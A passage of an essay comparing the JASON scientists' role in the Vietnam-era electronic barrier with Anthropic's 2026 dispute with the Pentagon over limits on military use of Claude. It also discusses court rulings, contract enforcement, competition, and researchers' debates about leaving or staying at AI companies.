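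A federal appeals court in Washington, which does not hear appeals from California, ruled the other way in a separate case. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

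### Control after delivery

Once the barrier's designers had handed over their report, McNamara and the commanders could change the plan as they liked. Kistiakowsky's committee stayed on to advise, but it could not switch off a sensor or stop an air strike. How much control an AI company keeps depends on where its model runs. If the military uses the model through the company's own servers, the company can look for forbidden uses, alter the model or cut off access. If the model runs on a closed military network, the company may be able to do little after delivery except withhold the next version. Its influence would then come mostly from how it had trained the model.

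A customer may also distrust a supplier that keeps control of its product. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. In a court filing in March, an Anthropic executive answered that the company could not do this once the military was running the model. If so, Anthropic's position was somewhat like JASON's. It could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not supervise each use.

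### Limits in writing

The scientists' barrier report set no conditions on how the Pentagon could use the system. Kistiakowsky had only McNamara's spoken assurance about the bombing, which meant little once McNamara was leaving. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes how Anthropic wanted a promise from the military itself. Such a promise, written into a contract, would not depend on one official staying in his job.

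A company would still find such a promise hard to enforce. It might never learn that someone had broken it on a secret network, and its main practical remedy would be to stop supplying the model. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but did not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's. Asking for written limits helped Anthropic mainly by revealing the Pentagon's position before the company went further. Kistiakowsky, by contrast, worked on the barrier for more than a year before he concluded that it would probably help to expand the war.

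The scope of the limits also matters. Anthropic's two limits would probably have allowed Igloo White. Even its most automated attacks had people at every step, although the crew often did not see a truck. A rule requiring a human in the loop does not require that person to know much about the target. Nor would it have kept cluster bombs away from villages along the Trail, and the rule on surveillance protected only Americans.

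### Money

Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic's contract was worth up to forty times JASON's annual cost in the mid-1960s. The Jasons had university salaries and could refuse a problem without endangering their livelihoods, while an AI company has to pay for its computers and staff and answer to investors. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public.

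Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract, so money did not decide the dispute. The supply-chain label could have cost the company much more, because it threatened unrelated business with military contractors. That threat would have meant little to a professor who consulted for the Pentagon in the summer. The government can therefore press an AI company in a way it could not press JASON, although the courts disagree about how far the government may go.

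Competition adds to the pressure. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that it pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He was writing about AI risks in general, but the argument also applies to military contracts, where a company that insists on limits may lose the work to a rival that accepts weaker ones.

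### Secrecy

The argument over Claude was public almost from the start. Protect Democracy reports that dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although their employers were its competitors. By contrast, Kistiakowsky received support in private letters when he resigned.

The public still cannot see most of what the military does with AI on classified networks, and the companies have secrets of their own. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's safety committees a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is only their account, and it is not about military work. But the Jasons would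 have recognised the problem it describes, that the people who know most about a risk are not sure what they may say about it.

### Finding another supplier

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. About six months after Anthropic sued, the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October, and the military was already deploying AI models tuned for its own use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

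The argument that someone else would do the work is stronger for AI than it was for the barrier, because the Pentagon still had several other companies to choose from. By refusing, Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it objected to, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them.

A refusal would have more effect if several companies held to the same limits. The Pentagon would then have to accept the limits, rely on weaker models, or try to force the companies to drop them. The brief from OpenAI and Google staff suggests that many of their researchers might support shared limits, but OpenAI made its deal while Anthropic was still fighting over the terms. Kistiakowsky's committee had a similar problem, since its members discussed resigning together but most of them stayed.

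### Leaving and staying

A broader argument about influence from inside began that autumn, and it was more about the AI companies than their military contracts. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. He thought the safety work was real but inadequate, and that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

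Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other important staff members also endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They at least avoided the silence of the effectiveness trap, since they criticised the race in public and kept their jobs. But speaking out did not guarantee that anyone would act, and the Pentagon's technology chief dismissed Coxon's warning.

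A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked researchers to go further. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted there were "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be less responsible. He also wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

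Hubinger's statement came before this appeal, but it shows how someone could accept most of the warning and still choose to stay. An earlier example is Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he discussed his intentions and the wider question of safety-minded people working at AI companies. Someone in such a job can try to change the product directly, which Kistiakowsky could not do once the services had taken over the barrier.

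Bengio's objection resembles what went wrong with the barrier. Some of its designers hoped it would replace the bombing, but the Pentagon used it alongside the bombing. Safety researchers may likewise hope that their work will make AI development more careful, and find that it only makes the next model easier to release. In 1972, JASON's critics could offer anyone who left little beyond a clear conscience and a place in the antiwar movement. Bengio could point to LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in Montreal to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That makes leaving easier, but a non-profit cannot change what the AI companies do unless they adopt its methods or governments make them.

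Employees who stay can also act together. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Replacing hundreds of staff would be much harder for a company than replacing Kistiakowsky's small committee would have been for the Pentagon.

### Where the comparison fails

Judging by JASON's history alone could lead readers to underestimate AI developers' influence over the military. The Pentagon had other engineers who could finish the barrier without the professors, but it has no comparable way to build a leading AI model from a sixty-page report. It depends on a few companies for such models, so an agreement among them, or a refusal by much of their staff, could affect it far more than the Jasons could have.

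The comparison also overstates the developers' influence. McNamara asked the JASON scientists whether the bombing was working and used their answer. A contract to supply an AI model gives a company no such standing to judge a war. Anthropic's limits covered particular uses of its own product, and the company could have won the whole dispute without affecting any decision about where or why the United States fights.

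The two groups' fears also differ. Kistiakowsky feared that officials would use a working barrier to expand the war, while Coxon and Bengio fear that people will lose control of the technology itself, whoever is using it. Nobody worried about losing control of the sensors in Laos. For people who share Coxon and Bengio's fear, even a perfectly enforced contract with the Pentagon would leave most of the danger, because the companies could still build more powerful models.
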